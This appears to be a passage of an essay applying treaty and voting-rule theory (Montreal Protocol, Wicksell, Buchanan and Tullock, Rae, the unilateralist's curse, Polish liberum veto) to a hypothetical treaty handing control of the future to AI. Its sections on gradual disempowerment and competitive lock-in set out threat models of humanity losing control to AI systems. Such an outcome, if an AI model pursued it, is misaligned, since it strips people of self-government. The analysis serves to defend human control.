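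The fund helped India convert its factories, but this doesn't cast doubt on India's consent, because the treaty itself created those costs. A treaty authorising a handover to AI could also offer money, perhaps a share of the wealth that AI systems produce. But reimbursing the costs of compliance would not compensate a people for losing the power to govern itself, so the payment would look much more like a purchase of the government's agreement.

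All these measures relied on other ways of keeping food cold. Earth Negotiations Bulletin concludes that the Protocol would not have worked without alternatives to the banned chemicals. The treaty gave companies a stable timetable for developing those alternatives.

### How a majority can bind every party

A state that ratifies the Protocol also agrees that other states may tighten its obligations later. Article 2(9) sets out a procedure for "adjustments", which change the controls on chemicals the treaty already covers. The Secretariat must send a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The adjustment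 then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

The parties must adopt an amendment to control a new group of chemicals, as they did with HFCs, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

Adjustments can be far-reaching. In 1990 the parties decided that industrialised countries should stop producing and using CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they moved the deadline to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. A chemical company that had planned its investments around the 2000 deadline lost four years, whether or not its government would have accepted the 1996 deadline in 1987.

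The voting rule originally favoured large users more. The 1987 text required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the London Amendment shows that it replaced this test with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. Developing countries could now block an adjustment as a group, however little they consumed. Industrialised countries kept a similar power, which the old test would have weakened as they phased out the chemicals.

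In practice the parties do not vote. In July 2026 they were still arguing about who should sit on the committee that examines non-compliance, and the head of the Secretariat hoped to avoid a vote, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted would be the first under the Protocol. The parties approved the members by acclamation. The voting rule may still influence negotiations, because a government that expects to lose a vote has good reason to compromise. The preference for consensus can also leave matters undecided, as it did at the November 2026 meeting, where the parties could not agree on how to run new atmospheric monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

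Every state agreed to join the Montreal Protocol, the leading example of universal consent, but the Protocol lets a two-thirds majority overrule individual states on some later decisions. Copying this procedure into a handover treaty would be much more dangerous than using it for ozone. All 193 UN members might ratify a modest delegation to AI systems, and a two-thirds majority might later "adjust" it into a permanent surrender. The ratifications would be genuine, but a third of the world's governments could have opposed the surrender. To prevent this, drafters would have to require a new treaty, with a new round of ratifications, for any step that made the transfer harder to reverse.

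### The Geneva Conventions and the Convention on the Rights of the Child

Participation became universal when Timor-Leste joined in 2009. The parties' *Decision XXI/24* describes the ozone treaties as the first deposited with the UN Secretary-General to be joined by every state. By 2006, every state had already joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians and are deposited with Switzerland. The Ozone Secretariat therefore overstated the achievement when it called universal participation "unprecedented by any treaty". Every UN member except the United States is also a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

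| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed to start | In force | Membership in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions | 1949 | 2 | 1950 | 196 states; universal |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 11, with two thirds of consumption | 1989 | 198 parties; universal |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1989 | 20 | 1990 | 196 parties; the United States is missing |
| Kigali Amendment | 2016 | 20 | 2019 | 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties |

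All of these agreements took effect before every state had ratified them. If they had required universal ratification, the Convention on the Rights of the Child would still not be in force anywhere, because no American president has sent it to the Senate, and the Geneva Conventions would have protected nobody for more than half a century.

Universal ratification can be weak evidence of compliance, because a government gives up little by ratifying a treaty it doubts anyone will enforce. Every state is a party to the Geneva Conventions, yet some have bombed hospitals and tortured prisoners. States have generally complied much better with the Montreal Protocol, although there have been violations, including illegal production of CFC-11.

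Some governments commit to less than their ratification suggests by attaching reservations, which are statements made on joining a treaty that exclude or change the effect of some of its provisions. Saudi Arabia joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child with a reservation to all articles that conflict with Islamic law. Iran reserved the right not to apply any provisions incompatible with Islamic law or its own legislation. Other governments can hardly tell from such wording what these states have promised, and Iran can change the extent of its promise by changing its legislation.

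International law forbids reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, but it mostly leaves each of the other parties to decide whether a reservation is incompatible. Several European governments objected to the broadest reservations to the children's convention, but they did not exclude the states that made those reservations, which still count among its 196 parties.

Even a narrow reservation can matter greatly. Under the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, prisoners convicted of crimes they committed before capture keep the convention's protection. North Vietnam joined in 1957 with a reservation denying that protection to prisoners convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity. It later treated captured American airmen as war criminals and refused them prisoner-of-war status, although no court had convicted them.

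Article 18 of the Montreal Protocol bans reservations. A handover treaty would need the same rule. Otherwise one government could exclude its nuclear forces and another could exclude anything contrary to its constitution, and the 193 ratifications would not all be for the same arrangement. The ban would make universal ratification harder to reach, because doubtful governments could not join on easier terms. It still seems worthwhile, since ratification subject to a large exception would be poor evidence of consent to a handover.

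### Why the precedent fits a handover badly

By the time Timor-Leste joined, the parties had already phased out 97 per cent of the chemicals the Protocol controlled, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Timor-Leste's ratification was welcome, but the parties had not needed its permission to begin. Its refusal could not have stopped the treaty and would have had little effect on the ozone layer.

A handover treaty could collect 193 ratifications in the same way. A few powerful states would put it into effect, and the others would join over the next twenty years as staying out became harder. The last governments to ratify would be accepting AI systems that already ran most of the world around them. Their consent would be very little evidence that the first states had been entitled to begin the handover.

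A clause that delayed any transfer of control until every state had ratified would prevent this. But the treaty could not then use the trade restrictions that helped make the Montreal Protocol universal, because those apply between members and non-members only once a treaty is in force. Drafters could still promise money and long transition periods in advance. States could also threaten trade penalties outside the treaty, but ratifications won that way would be open to the same doubts as consent to TRIPS. The Montreal Protocol therefore gives little reason to expect that a handover treaty could win every state's ratification before it took effect.

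The Montreal Protocol restrains an activity that harms other people, so when the first parties began cutting their use of CFCs, states that had not joined also benefited from less damage to the ozone layer. A treaty authorising the handover of the future to AI would expose states outside it to a danger they had not accepted. A treaty prohibiting the most dangerous AI development is closer to the Montreal Protocol, because it could start with the few states that have the necessary chips and laboratories and do some good before the rest joined.

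Even a treaty banning the most advanced AI would lack one of the Protocol's main advantages, good substitutes for what it banned. Companies could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost, and their customers still had cold food and working air conditioners. Less capable AI might be an adequate substitute for many purposes, but a government that expected the most advanced systems to bring military superiority would be giving up much more than companies did with CFCs. If a people surrendered the power to govern itself, it is hard to think of anything that could replace it.

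Finally, parties to the Protocol can change their minds. Under Article 19, a state that has been subject to the first CFC controls for four years may leave on one year's notice. The parties can also correct mistakes together. Earth Negotiations Bulletin recounts that they initially welcomed HFCs as a replacement for more harmful chemicals without considering their effect on the climate. By 2016, demand for HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce it. If governments permanently surrendered control to AI and then discovered a comparable mistake, they could neither amend the arrangement nor leave it.

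## What a unanimity rule protects and what it costs

If a state could neither amend a handover nor leave it, its only protection would be the power to refuse it at the start. A unanimity rule gives every state that power. The best-known arguments for such a rule come from economists writing about taxes.

### Wicksell's taxpayers

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell asked how a parliament could spend public money without forcing some people to pay for what benefits others. In the essay later translated as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), he proposed that parliament vote on each expense together with the taxes to fund it, and pass the package only if everyone agreed. Suppose a harbour would cost 6 million crowns and be worth 10 million to the people who used it. Some division of the cost must leave every group better off, so every group's representatives could vote for it.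 Wicksell concluded that if they search and find no such division, the harbour is not worth building. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, adds that the proposal had a precedent in Sweden, where farmers without other representation in parliament could veto new taxes. Wicksell even expected unanimity to make government larger, because people would stop resisting useful projects once they knew that nobody could overcharge them.

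The argument depends on being able to compensate the losers. Parliament can divide the cost of a harbour because the cost is money. Losing self-government is not a monetary loss, and most of any compensation for it would have to come after the transfer, from AI systems that nobody could force to pay. We could therefore conclude less from a failed vote on a handover than from a failed vote on a harbour. The losses might have exceeded the gains, or it might only be that governments could not make a promise of compensation believable.

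Wicksell also thought that consent produces just results only if people start from a just position. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) quotes Wicksell's remark that it would be absurd to speak of "a just part of an unjust whole". He wanted inheritance taxes and land reform to correct the starting position, but the rich would have vetoed both under his own rule, and he never resolved the conflict. Governments also start from unequal positions, and one that urgently needs debt relief is less free to refuse a treaty. Wicksell eventually accepted majorities such as three quarters or seven eighths, because a single veto could block what nearly everyone wanted.

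### External costs and decision costs

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned Wicksell's idea into a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She faces two kinds of cost.

External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against her interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that people fail to reach. These rise as more people have to agree, and rise steeply near unanimity. When everyone must agree, each member has a monopoly on consent the others need, so they can't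 replace a member who demands too much, as they could under majority rule.

If *k* is the number of people who must agree, *C*(*k*) the external costs and *D*(*k*) the decision costs, the best rule is the value of *k* that makes this sum smallest:

*C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

Someone choosing a voting rule would choose unanimity if decision costs were zero. Buchanan and Tullock point out in their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* that she would choose a dictator if she cared only about decision costs. They find nothing special about a simple majority and see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49.

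When a decision could do grave harm, the best voting rule is closer to unanimity, because external costs fall more slowly as more people are required to agree. For road repairs, requiring half the town to agree stops most of the bad schemes, and requiring more votes adds little protection. If a decision could destroy someone's basic rights, external costs stay high until almost everyone must agree, since even a small chance of being outvoted is a serious danger. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a zoning law that requires nearly all the neighbours to agree before the owner of a plot can change its use. That law protects the value of the neighbours' houses, and a permanent handover to AI would put far more at risk.

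The case for unanimity is stronger when a decision is irreversible. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that people can reasonably accept less than unanimity because they expect to win some and lose others over a long series of votes. Nobody outvoted on a permanent surrender of control to AI could expect to make up the loss in a later vote.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory fits states less well because it assumes that nobody can predict who will usually win. They concede that it has little relevance where a dominant group already has a clear advantage. The few governments with advanced chips and AI laboratories know roughly how each rule would affect them, so they would have little reason to choose a rule as if they might turn out to be a state without either.

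### Why Rae preferred a majority

The political scientist Douglas Rae thought that this reasoning gave too much weight to one kind of disappointment. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) considered both the member who opposes a proposal that passes and the member who supports one that fails. He assumed that members vote independently, that each is as likely to vote yes as no, and that both disappointments are equally bad. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that under these assumptions a simple majority makes disappointment less likely than any other rule does.

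In a committee of five, a member gets her way 69 per cent of the time under majority rule but only 53 per cent under unanimity. Under unanimity she can stop anything she opposes, but a proposal she supports passes only if the other four support it too, which happens one time in sixteen. With 193 members, majority rule has a smaller advantage, at about 53 per cent to 50 per cent.

The theorem does not settle which rule to use for a handover because the two disappointments would not be equally bad. *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (2019) gives a formula for such cases. Suppose that a proposal could affect each voter by any amount between a loss of *a* and a gain of *b*, with every amount in that range equally likely. The share of yes votes that best separates good proposals from bad ones is then

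*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The average yes voter's gain is half the best gain, and the average no voter's loss is half the worst loss, so a proposal needs enough yes voters for their gains to outweigh the others' losses. Half the votes are enough if the worst loss equals the best gain, but the proposal needs 90 per cent if the worst loss is nine times the best gain. Among 193 voters, one no vote outweighs 192 yes votes only if the worst loss is more than 192 times the best gain.

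Someone who thinks a handover could end humanity may find that ratio easy to accept. But an advocate who expects AI rule to benefit billions of future minds would say the possible gains are just as vast, which would bring the threshold back towards half. On this approach, the gravity of the decision can justify unanimity only if the possible losses greatly exceed the possible gains, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they do.

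A defender of consent would reject the formula at an earlier step because it lets one state's gain cancel another's loss. On this view, which *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) defends, any threshold below unanimity binds some of the people affected without their authorisation. That may be worth accepting, but the paper argues that we should not call the result consent.

Another defence of majority rule is that it lets losers try again. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that it protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. This is a good argument for using majority rule to decide taxes or civil rights, where a new coalition can repeal what the last one did, but it doesn't support using it to decide on a permanent surrender, which can't be repealed.

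Rae (1975) later made the more troubling objection, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, that universal consent is logically impossible when people disagree, because failing to act is also a choice. If one member wants a change and another opposes it, a unanimity rule imposes the existing situation on the first. Rae remarks that the rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than help feed someone else's sick child. A veto protects whoever prefers what happens without a decision, so we need to know what would happen to AI without one.

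### The chance that 193 states agree

Even a very popular treaty has little chance of unanimous support if states decide independently. If each state agrees with probability *p*, the probability that all 193 agree is *p*¹⁹³.

| Chance that each state agrees | Average number of refusals | Chance that all 193 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 10 | about 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | about 2 | about 0.14 |
| 0.999 | about 0.2 | about 0.82 |

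A treaty that each state had a 95 per cent chance of accepting would pass about once in 20,000 attempts. For the treaty to have an even chance of passing, each state would have to be more than 99.6 per cent likely to accept it.

In practice, states do not decide independently. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and fund moved many governments in the same direction, and regional groups of states often coordinate their positions. If the 193 states formed twenty blocs whose members always voted together, and each bloc had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would rise from 0.00005 to 0.36. If every government followed the same adviser, and that adviser had a 95 per cent chance of recommending ratification, the chance would be 0.95.

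But whatever makes unanimity more likely also makes it weaker evidence that the treaty is right. In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) studied groups whose members want the same thing but may judge the facts differently. For such groups, the best voting threshold depends on the members' ability, the size of the group, and how strongly the rule should favour the status quo.

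Suppose the evidence beforehand is evenly balanced and each government independently has a 60 per cent chance of judging a handover correctly. Each yes multiplies the odds that the handover is good by 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. A vote of 114 to 79 would then put the odds above a million to one in favour. Even if wrongly approving a handover were a million times worse than wrongly refusing it, 114 votes would be enough. Requiring the other 79 would add delay without improving the decision.

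That surprising result no longer holds if the governments are poor judges or copy one another. At 51 per cent accuracy, even a vote of 193 to 0 gives odds of only a little over 2,000 to one. If all 193 rely on the same five independent advisers, each right 60 per cent of the time, unanimous approval gives odds of less than eight to one. The vote of a government that would have ratified under pressure whatever it believed adds nothing to the odds.

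Unanimity is a needlessly strict test of whether a handover is wise if many governments judge well and independently, and an unreliable one if they do not. The better justification for requiring it is that it protects each state from having the decision imposed on it, whether or not that state is a good judge of AI.

### The unilateralist's curse

The opposite of a unanimity rule is one that lets any single actor go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why such a rule goes wrong even when everyone means well. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide it would be a mistake, but the twentieth expects more benefit than harm and does it anyway.

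In their model, *N* actors each estimate the value of a project, and each estimate equals the true value, *V*, plus a random error. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the actors' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One actor working alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. Because the most optimistic actor decides, the chance that the project goes ahead rises to about half with four actors and 82 per cent with ten, even if the average estimate is very accurate.

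Under unanimity, the most reluctant actor decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays dead. Their modern examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify. If 193 states judge a treaty whose true value is +2, with the same errors as before, the chance that all of them approve is about 1 per cent. At +3 it is 77 per cent, because even a government that badly underestimates the treaty will usually still judge it worthwhile.

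*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that sensible actors would notice that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, and would treat everyone else's restraint as a reason to doubt their own optimism. A government considering a veto can reason in a similar way. Its refusal is decisive only if the other 192 have accepted, and so much agreement suggests that its doubts are mistaken. Yet if every doubtful government reasoned like this and ratified, their agreement would no longer be evidence against those doubts. In the post's model, the stable result is that such actors follow their own impressions only some of the time.

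The post's formulas also apply to vetoes. Suppose each government's impression of a treaty is right three times in four, good and bad treaties are equally common, and blocking a good treaty is as bad as approving a bad one. Under a unanimity rule, a very large group then blocks 42 per cent of good treaties and approves 19 per cent of bad ones. A majority vote among the same governments would almost never be wrong. If approving a bad treaty is instead 99 times worse than blocking a good one, governments use their vetoes more readily, so about one bad treaty in 5,000 passes but 94 per cent of good ones fail.

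The safety of a unanimity rule therefore depends on governments being willing to refuse alone. Before deferring to the other 192, a doubtful government should ask how they reached their decisions. If they all consulted the same few AI models, its doubts might be the only independent evidence available.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote, which follows the middle estimate and ignores the extremes. This advice is sensible when actors want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. But a state that refuses to live under AI rule may accept the others' estimates and simply want to keep governing itself, and no number of outside estimates can show that this preference is mistaken.

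### Permission and prohibition

Suppose diplomats present two treaties on the same day, one authorising the handover of the future to AI and one prohibiting it. Each requires ratification by all 193 states. Both fail, because the government most worried about AI blocks the authorisation and the government most hopeful about AI blocks the prohibition.

The outcome of the two vetoes favours the hopeful government, because without a ban every company and government able to build the systems may continue. The unilateralist's curse then applies to them in its original form. If ten builders each judged a harmful project by the model above, the chance that at least one would proceed is 82 per cent. Requiring unanimity for the ban would have given the decision to the most optimistic builder.

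Buchanan and Tullock's sum can explain why the authorising treaty needs unanimity and the prohibiting treaty needs a lower threshold. For the authorising treaty, the external costs dominate, since an outvoted state could lose its self-government for good. For the prohibiting treaty, the decision costs are the main danger, because they include the harm that continues while states fail to agree. An outvoted state would also lose something under a ban, perhaps new medicines or faster growth, but governments could repeal the ban if it proved to be a mistake.

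Supporters of handing the future to AI could object that this rigs the procedure against them. It does favour human control, and Rae was right that no default is neutral. But while people remain in control, they can still decide to hand it over, whereas they could not reverse a permanent handover. That is a good reason for the unequal treatment, provided that people do remain in control while they wait.

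### Does a mistaken refusal cost only delay?

The usual argument for strict rules on irreversible decisions is that states can vote again next year if they wrongly refuse a handover, but cannot undo one they wrongly accept.

A unanimity rule protects against a bad treaty less than it appears to, because supporters can keep reintroducing a rejected treaty, and a single approval is final. Suppose a bad treaty has a 14 per cent chance of unanimous approval at each vote, and its supporters bring it back every year. If the votes are independent, it has about a 95 per cent chance of passing within twenty years. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring every state to ratify twice, ten years apart. If the two decisions were independent, the chance of passing would fall to about 2 per cent for each pair of votes.

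Delay can also be very long, because a government that objects on principle may refuse every time. If advocates are right about the benefits, people will suffer in the meantime from wars or diseases that wiser rulers would have prevented. This harm is real, but advocates often overstate it. AI systems can help cure a disease without having final authority over anyone, so the delay postpones only those benefits that depend on people being unable to overrule the machines.

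A unanimity rule may even encourage rash decisions. If governments expect that a treaty that fails now will never get another chance to win over all 193 states, some will ratify it before they have enough evidence.

The most serious problem is that people may lose control during the delay without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power. Machines would become cheaper and better than people at most jobs, including government work, and each organisation would have good reason to use them. Institutions that once depended on people would have less reason to serve them. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for instance, would need its citizens less than one that taxed their wages. The paper considers this loss of control potentially permanent and finds no concrete, plausible plan to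 stop it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could make such a process hard to reverse. Companies replace managers with AI because rivals who do so work faster, and then need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove the systems without risking a collapse, much as nobody can switch off the power grid today. Chin and colleagues add that humanity has no central authority that could notice the problem and correct it. Humanity has been resilient because its many separate parts fail in different ways, and widespread dependence on similar AI systems would weaken that protection.

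*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind two of these scenarios and describes a third, in which AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. That seems a lot to assume, since workers and voters have often resisted changes that threatened them. But resistance in one country may not be enough if its competitors carry on. If a gradual loss of control is even fairly likely, refusing an authorising treaty does not guarantee that people will still be in charge at the next vote.

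An advocate could use this to argue for ratifying. If people are going to lose control anyway, it would be better to hand it deliberately to AI systems that governments have tested than to let it pass to whichever systems the market favours. The argument has some force, but a prohibiting treaty or domestic laws that keep people in certain jobs might stop the drift. Ratifying for this reason would also weaken the consent, because a government that expected to lose control whatever it did would have no more real choice than the countries that accepted TRIPS.

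Wicksell's scheme contains a better response. Rae notes that it required unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it, so an expense would end once it lost unanimous support. Governments could apply the same rule to delegations to AI. An AI system's authority over a court or an army would expire after, say, five years unless every party renewed it, so doing nothing would return power to people. However, one state could threaten to withhold renewal to extract favours from the others. The rule would also work only while people could still do the job themselves, so each government would have to keep training judges and officers it might never need.

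## Holdouts: how one state can block or bargain

States withhold agreement to extract favours, but also because they think a treaty is wrong or because it would end an arrangement they profit from.

### Why a state might refuse

A state that sincerely objects believes the treaty would harm its people or violate a principle. It may sign if the drafters change the text, or it may never sign. A state that is bargaining would benefit from the treaty and hopes it will pass, but it knows the others need its signature and demands something in return.

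A state may hold out to protect an advantage it already has. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, gives the example of a country whose factories pollute its neighbour. Cleaner factories might benefit the two countries overall, but the polluter would pay the whole cost while the neighbour got much of the benefit. The polluter may therefore refuse, or agree only if it is paid at least as much as it would lose.

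Governments have good reasons to disguise which kind of holdout they are. A state that wants money will talk about principle, because the others will offer more if they believe it might really walk away. A military power that wants to keep its lead will also talk about principle, because admitting that motive would persuade few delegations.

### Ten states that each ask for a tenth

Suppose a treaty would bring the world's 193 states gains worth $100 billion in total, but only if all of them sign it. One government announces that it will sign for $10 billion. The others would still have $90 billion to share, so they would rather pay than lose the treaty.

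Then nine more governments make the same demand. Each wants $10 billion, a tenth of the total gain, which the others could easily afford to pay one state. But the ten demands add up to $100 billion and leave nothing for the remaining 183 states, which now have no reason to sign. Meeting an eleventh demand would leave the other 182 states a total of $10 billion worse off than they would be without the treaty.

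In general, if *h* holdouts each demand a share *s* of the gain, the fraction left for everyone else is

1 − *hs*

If ten states each asked for 2 per cent, 80 per cent would be left and the treaty would probably survive. But no holdout gains much by being moderate on its own, because if the other nine are greedy, its restraint may leave more for them to take.

This problem is worse because the last state to ratify has the most leverage. Once 192 states have ratified, the whole $100 billion depends on the remaining one, and the others would be better off paying it $99 billion to ratify than getting nothing. Every government can foresee this, so each has a reason to ratify late. A treaty that would benefit all 193 states might stall for years even if no government objects to it.

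The sponsors could refuse to pay and wait for the holdout to give in, since it would lose its own share of the benefits if the treaty failed. But they can't be sure that it is bluffing. The treaty may really cost that country $5 billion, and then a $5 billion payment would only cover its loss. But once the sponsors pay, the country's neighbours have a reason to report similar losses, and only the neighbours know whether those losses are real.

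### Guzman's case against consent

Guzman, writing as a law professor at Berkeley, concludes from problems like these that "international law has too much consent". Any agreement changes both the total benefit to states and how they share it. If every state must consent, only changes that leave no state worse off can pass. Economists call these Pareto improvements. The consent requirement therefore blocks many Kaldor-Hicks improvements, in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. This creates a bias towards the status quo, because an existing rule can survive even when most states would do better under another.

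In theory the winners can compensate the losers, as Wicksell wanted. Governments do this constantly, and Guzman thinks they should keep trying. But bargaining gets harder as more states join. Twenty-three states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement. By 2012 its successor, the WTO, had 153 members, and the round of talks it launched in 2001 had all but failed.

Guzman also examines the usual reasons for requiring consent. One is that states comply more readily with rules they have accepted. He replies that states often break those rules too, and that a rule can be worth having even if it is often broken, as the ban on war crimes is, though almost every major war involves some. Another reason is that consent makes rules legitimate, but most people would call a national parliament undemocratic if it could pass laws only unanimously. He grants that universal agreement is the best available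 evidence that a rule serves every state, but argues that states give up too many good rules to get that assurance.

His longest example is fishing. At a UN conference in 1958, governments agreed that overfishing threatened the world's fish stocks. But each would have done best if the others had cut their catches while its own fleet kept fishing as before. The conference settled on a duty to fish with "reasonable regard" for other states, which had little effect.

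Iceland then stopped waiting for agreement and claimed exclusive fishing rights within 12 miles of its coast. It extended the limit to 50 miles in 1972 and to 200 in 1975. Its forces cut British fishing lines and arrested fishermen. The International Court of Justice ruled for Britain in 1974, but Iceland ignored the ruling. Other coastal states were making similar claims, and 77 had 200-mile zones by 1982. The UN convention of that year accepted such zones, although Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed extending coastal rights. These three countries could no longer preserve the old open sea by withholding their consent, because coastal states had already claimed the waters.

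Guzman infers that taking away the status quo can sometimes bring holdouts to agree, as it did with TRIPS. He admits that this can feel like coercion and compares it to a thief's offer of "your money or your life". Only parties that can change the status quo by themselves can use this tactic, and a few governments with the strongest AI systems might be able to.

Guzman calls a clause that makes a treaty depend on every state's ratification the "doomsday" approach. The clause prevents states from staying out while benefiting from other states' restraint, but it makes the treaty fragile because some states may prefer no treaty at all. His example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had 189 members when he wrote. The four states outside it, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, had all acquired nuclear weapons. A doomsday clause would have let those four deprive the other 189 of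 the treaty.

Guzman doubts that states will accept a world legislature, so he proposes a more modest remedy. International organisations would issue more standards and recommendations without every member's consent, and governments would press reluctant states to follow them. These norms would not be legally binding, and a state could still ignore them or leave the organisation.

Guzman's argument does little to support a handover. He is discussing policies that bring large benefits and impose small burdens on a few states, and he says he would not support "a limitless delegation of authority" to any international body. A permanent surrender to AI would be such a delegation. A UN agency could recommend that governments defer to AI systems, but that would give those systems no right to rule a country that declined. His argument is more useful to supporters of a ban on dangerous AI, who could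 start with recommended limits and build pressure from there.

### What a small state would lose

Defenders of consent reply that a veto is often the only protection a weak state has. A country with a tiny army and a small market cannot threaten or pay other states, so it can only refuse.

Some of Guzman's own evidence supports requiring consent. Developing countries repeatedly blocked stronger patent rules for as long as they could refuse them and keep the old ones. The Security Council is the closest thing to a body that can bind states against their will. It has mostly used that power on "small, weak, or unpopular states", and its five permanent members can veto any measure aimed at them. Guzman also notes that a few European states developed most of the rules by which custom becomes law. The existing alternatives to consent therefore tend to leave weak states less protected than strong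 ones.

Guzman can answer that recommendations are much gentler than Security Council resolutions, and that large states use their vetoes too. Both points are fair, but they concern different uses of a veto. Tuvalu needs a veto when other governments want to take something from it, but it has a much weaker claim to one when they only want to make rules for themselves.

### A parliament that one deputy could close

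The best-known warning about vetoes comes from the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, whose nobles elected the king. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end a session by objecting, a right called the *liberum veto*, or free veto. Nobles valued it as a defence against the king and as proof of their equality, since a deputy for poor country gentry could stop the richest magnate in Lithuania.

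In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to prolonging the Sejm's session and left, and the others decided that the session had ended without result. Because the Sejm treated everything it passed in a session as one package, a single objection in the final week could destroy weeks of finished work, including laws nobody had opposed. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had chosen a speaker. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session, in 1736, passed any laws.

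Magnates and foreign envoys learned to pay deputies to break up sessions. New taxes needed the Sejm's agreement, so the army stayed small while neighbouring powers' armies grew. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the Polish constitution, including the veto. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country.

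The veto was not the only cause, since Poland's neighbours might have attacked even if it had been better governed. Deputies had found a partial way around the veto by forming "confederations", which decided by majority. But under the veto, an outsider who wanted Poland to stay weak had to bribe only one deputy.

If an AI treaty needed every state's consent, a company that wanted a handover would have to win over every reluctant government. To defeat a ban, it would need only one government, and it could choose whichever was easiest to win over.

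In a plan written for Polish reformers in the early 1770s, Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed keeping the veto only for fundamental laws. A deputy who used it alone would go before a special court six months later, and the court would have to either condemn him to death or give him public honours for life. The proposal is absurdly harsh, but it responds to a real difficulty, which is that the other deputies may not find out until much later whether a lone objector was protecting the country or betraying it for money.

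### Rhode Island and the import duty

The United States had a similar problem under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Congress could not levy taxes, and any change to the Articles needed the agreement of all thirteen state legislatures. In February 1781 Congress asked for the power to collect a 5 per cent duty on imports to repay its war debts. Nearly all the states agreed within two years. Rhode Island's assembly rejected the duty unanimously in November 1782, Virginia withdrew its approval soon afterwards, and the plan failed.

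A state can have mixed motives for a single refusal. Rhode Island complained that the duty would fall hardest on trading states like itself, an objection that protected its own advantage. It also objected to federal collectors "unknown and unaccountable" to the state, and to a revenue with no limit of time or amount, which it said would make Congress independent of the people it served. These last two were serious constitutional objections, and they would apply with far more force to AI systems that nobody could remove.

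Congress tried again in 1783, with a duty limited to twenty-five years and collectors appointed by the states. These concessions eventually won over Rhode Island, but the plan still needed the consent of every other state. New York, which earned a large income from its own port, agreed only on conditions that Congress would not accept, and this plan also failed in 1786.

The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 provided that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it, though only among those states. This broke the Articles' rule that amendments needed unanimous consent, and James Madison defended the change by pointing to the absurdity of letting the "perverseness or corruption" of one state decide the fate of twelve. Rhode Island had sent no delegates, and in March 1788 its voters rejected the Constitution by about eleven to one in a referendum that most supporters boycotted.

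The new government began work in 1789 without Rhode Island. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with the state and demand money towards the war debt, and people in Providence talked of seceding from Rhode Island. The state's convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32 before the House of Representatives voted on the bill.

Nobody today thinks Rhode Island's membership in the Union is illegitimate, despite the threat and the two-vote margin. Later events did much to repair its consent, because the state got two senators, as many as Virginia, and its voters have taken part in federal elections ever since. A country that ratified a permanent handover by two votes under threat of a trade embargo would have no later elections in which to repair its consent.

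### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

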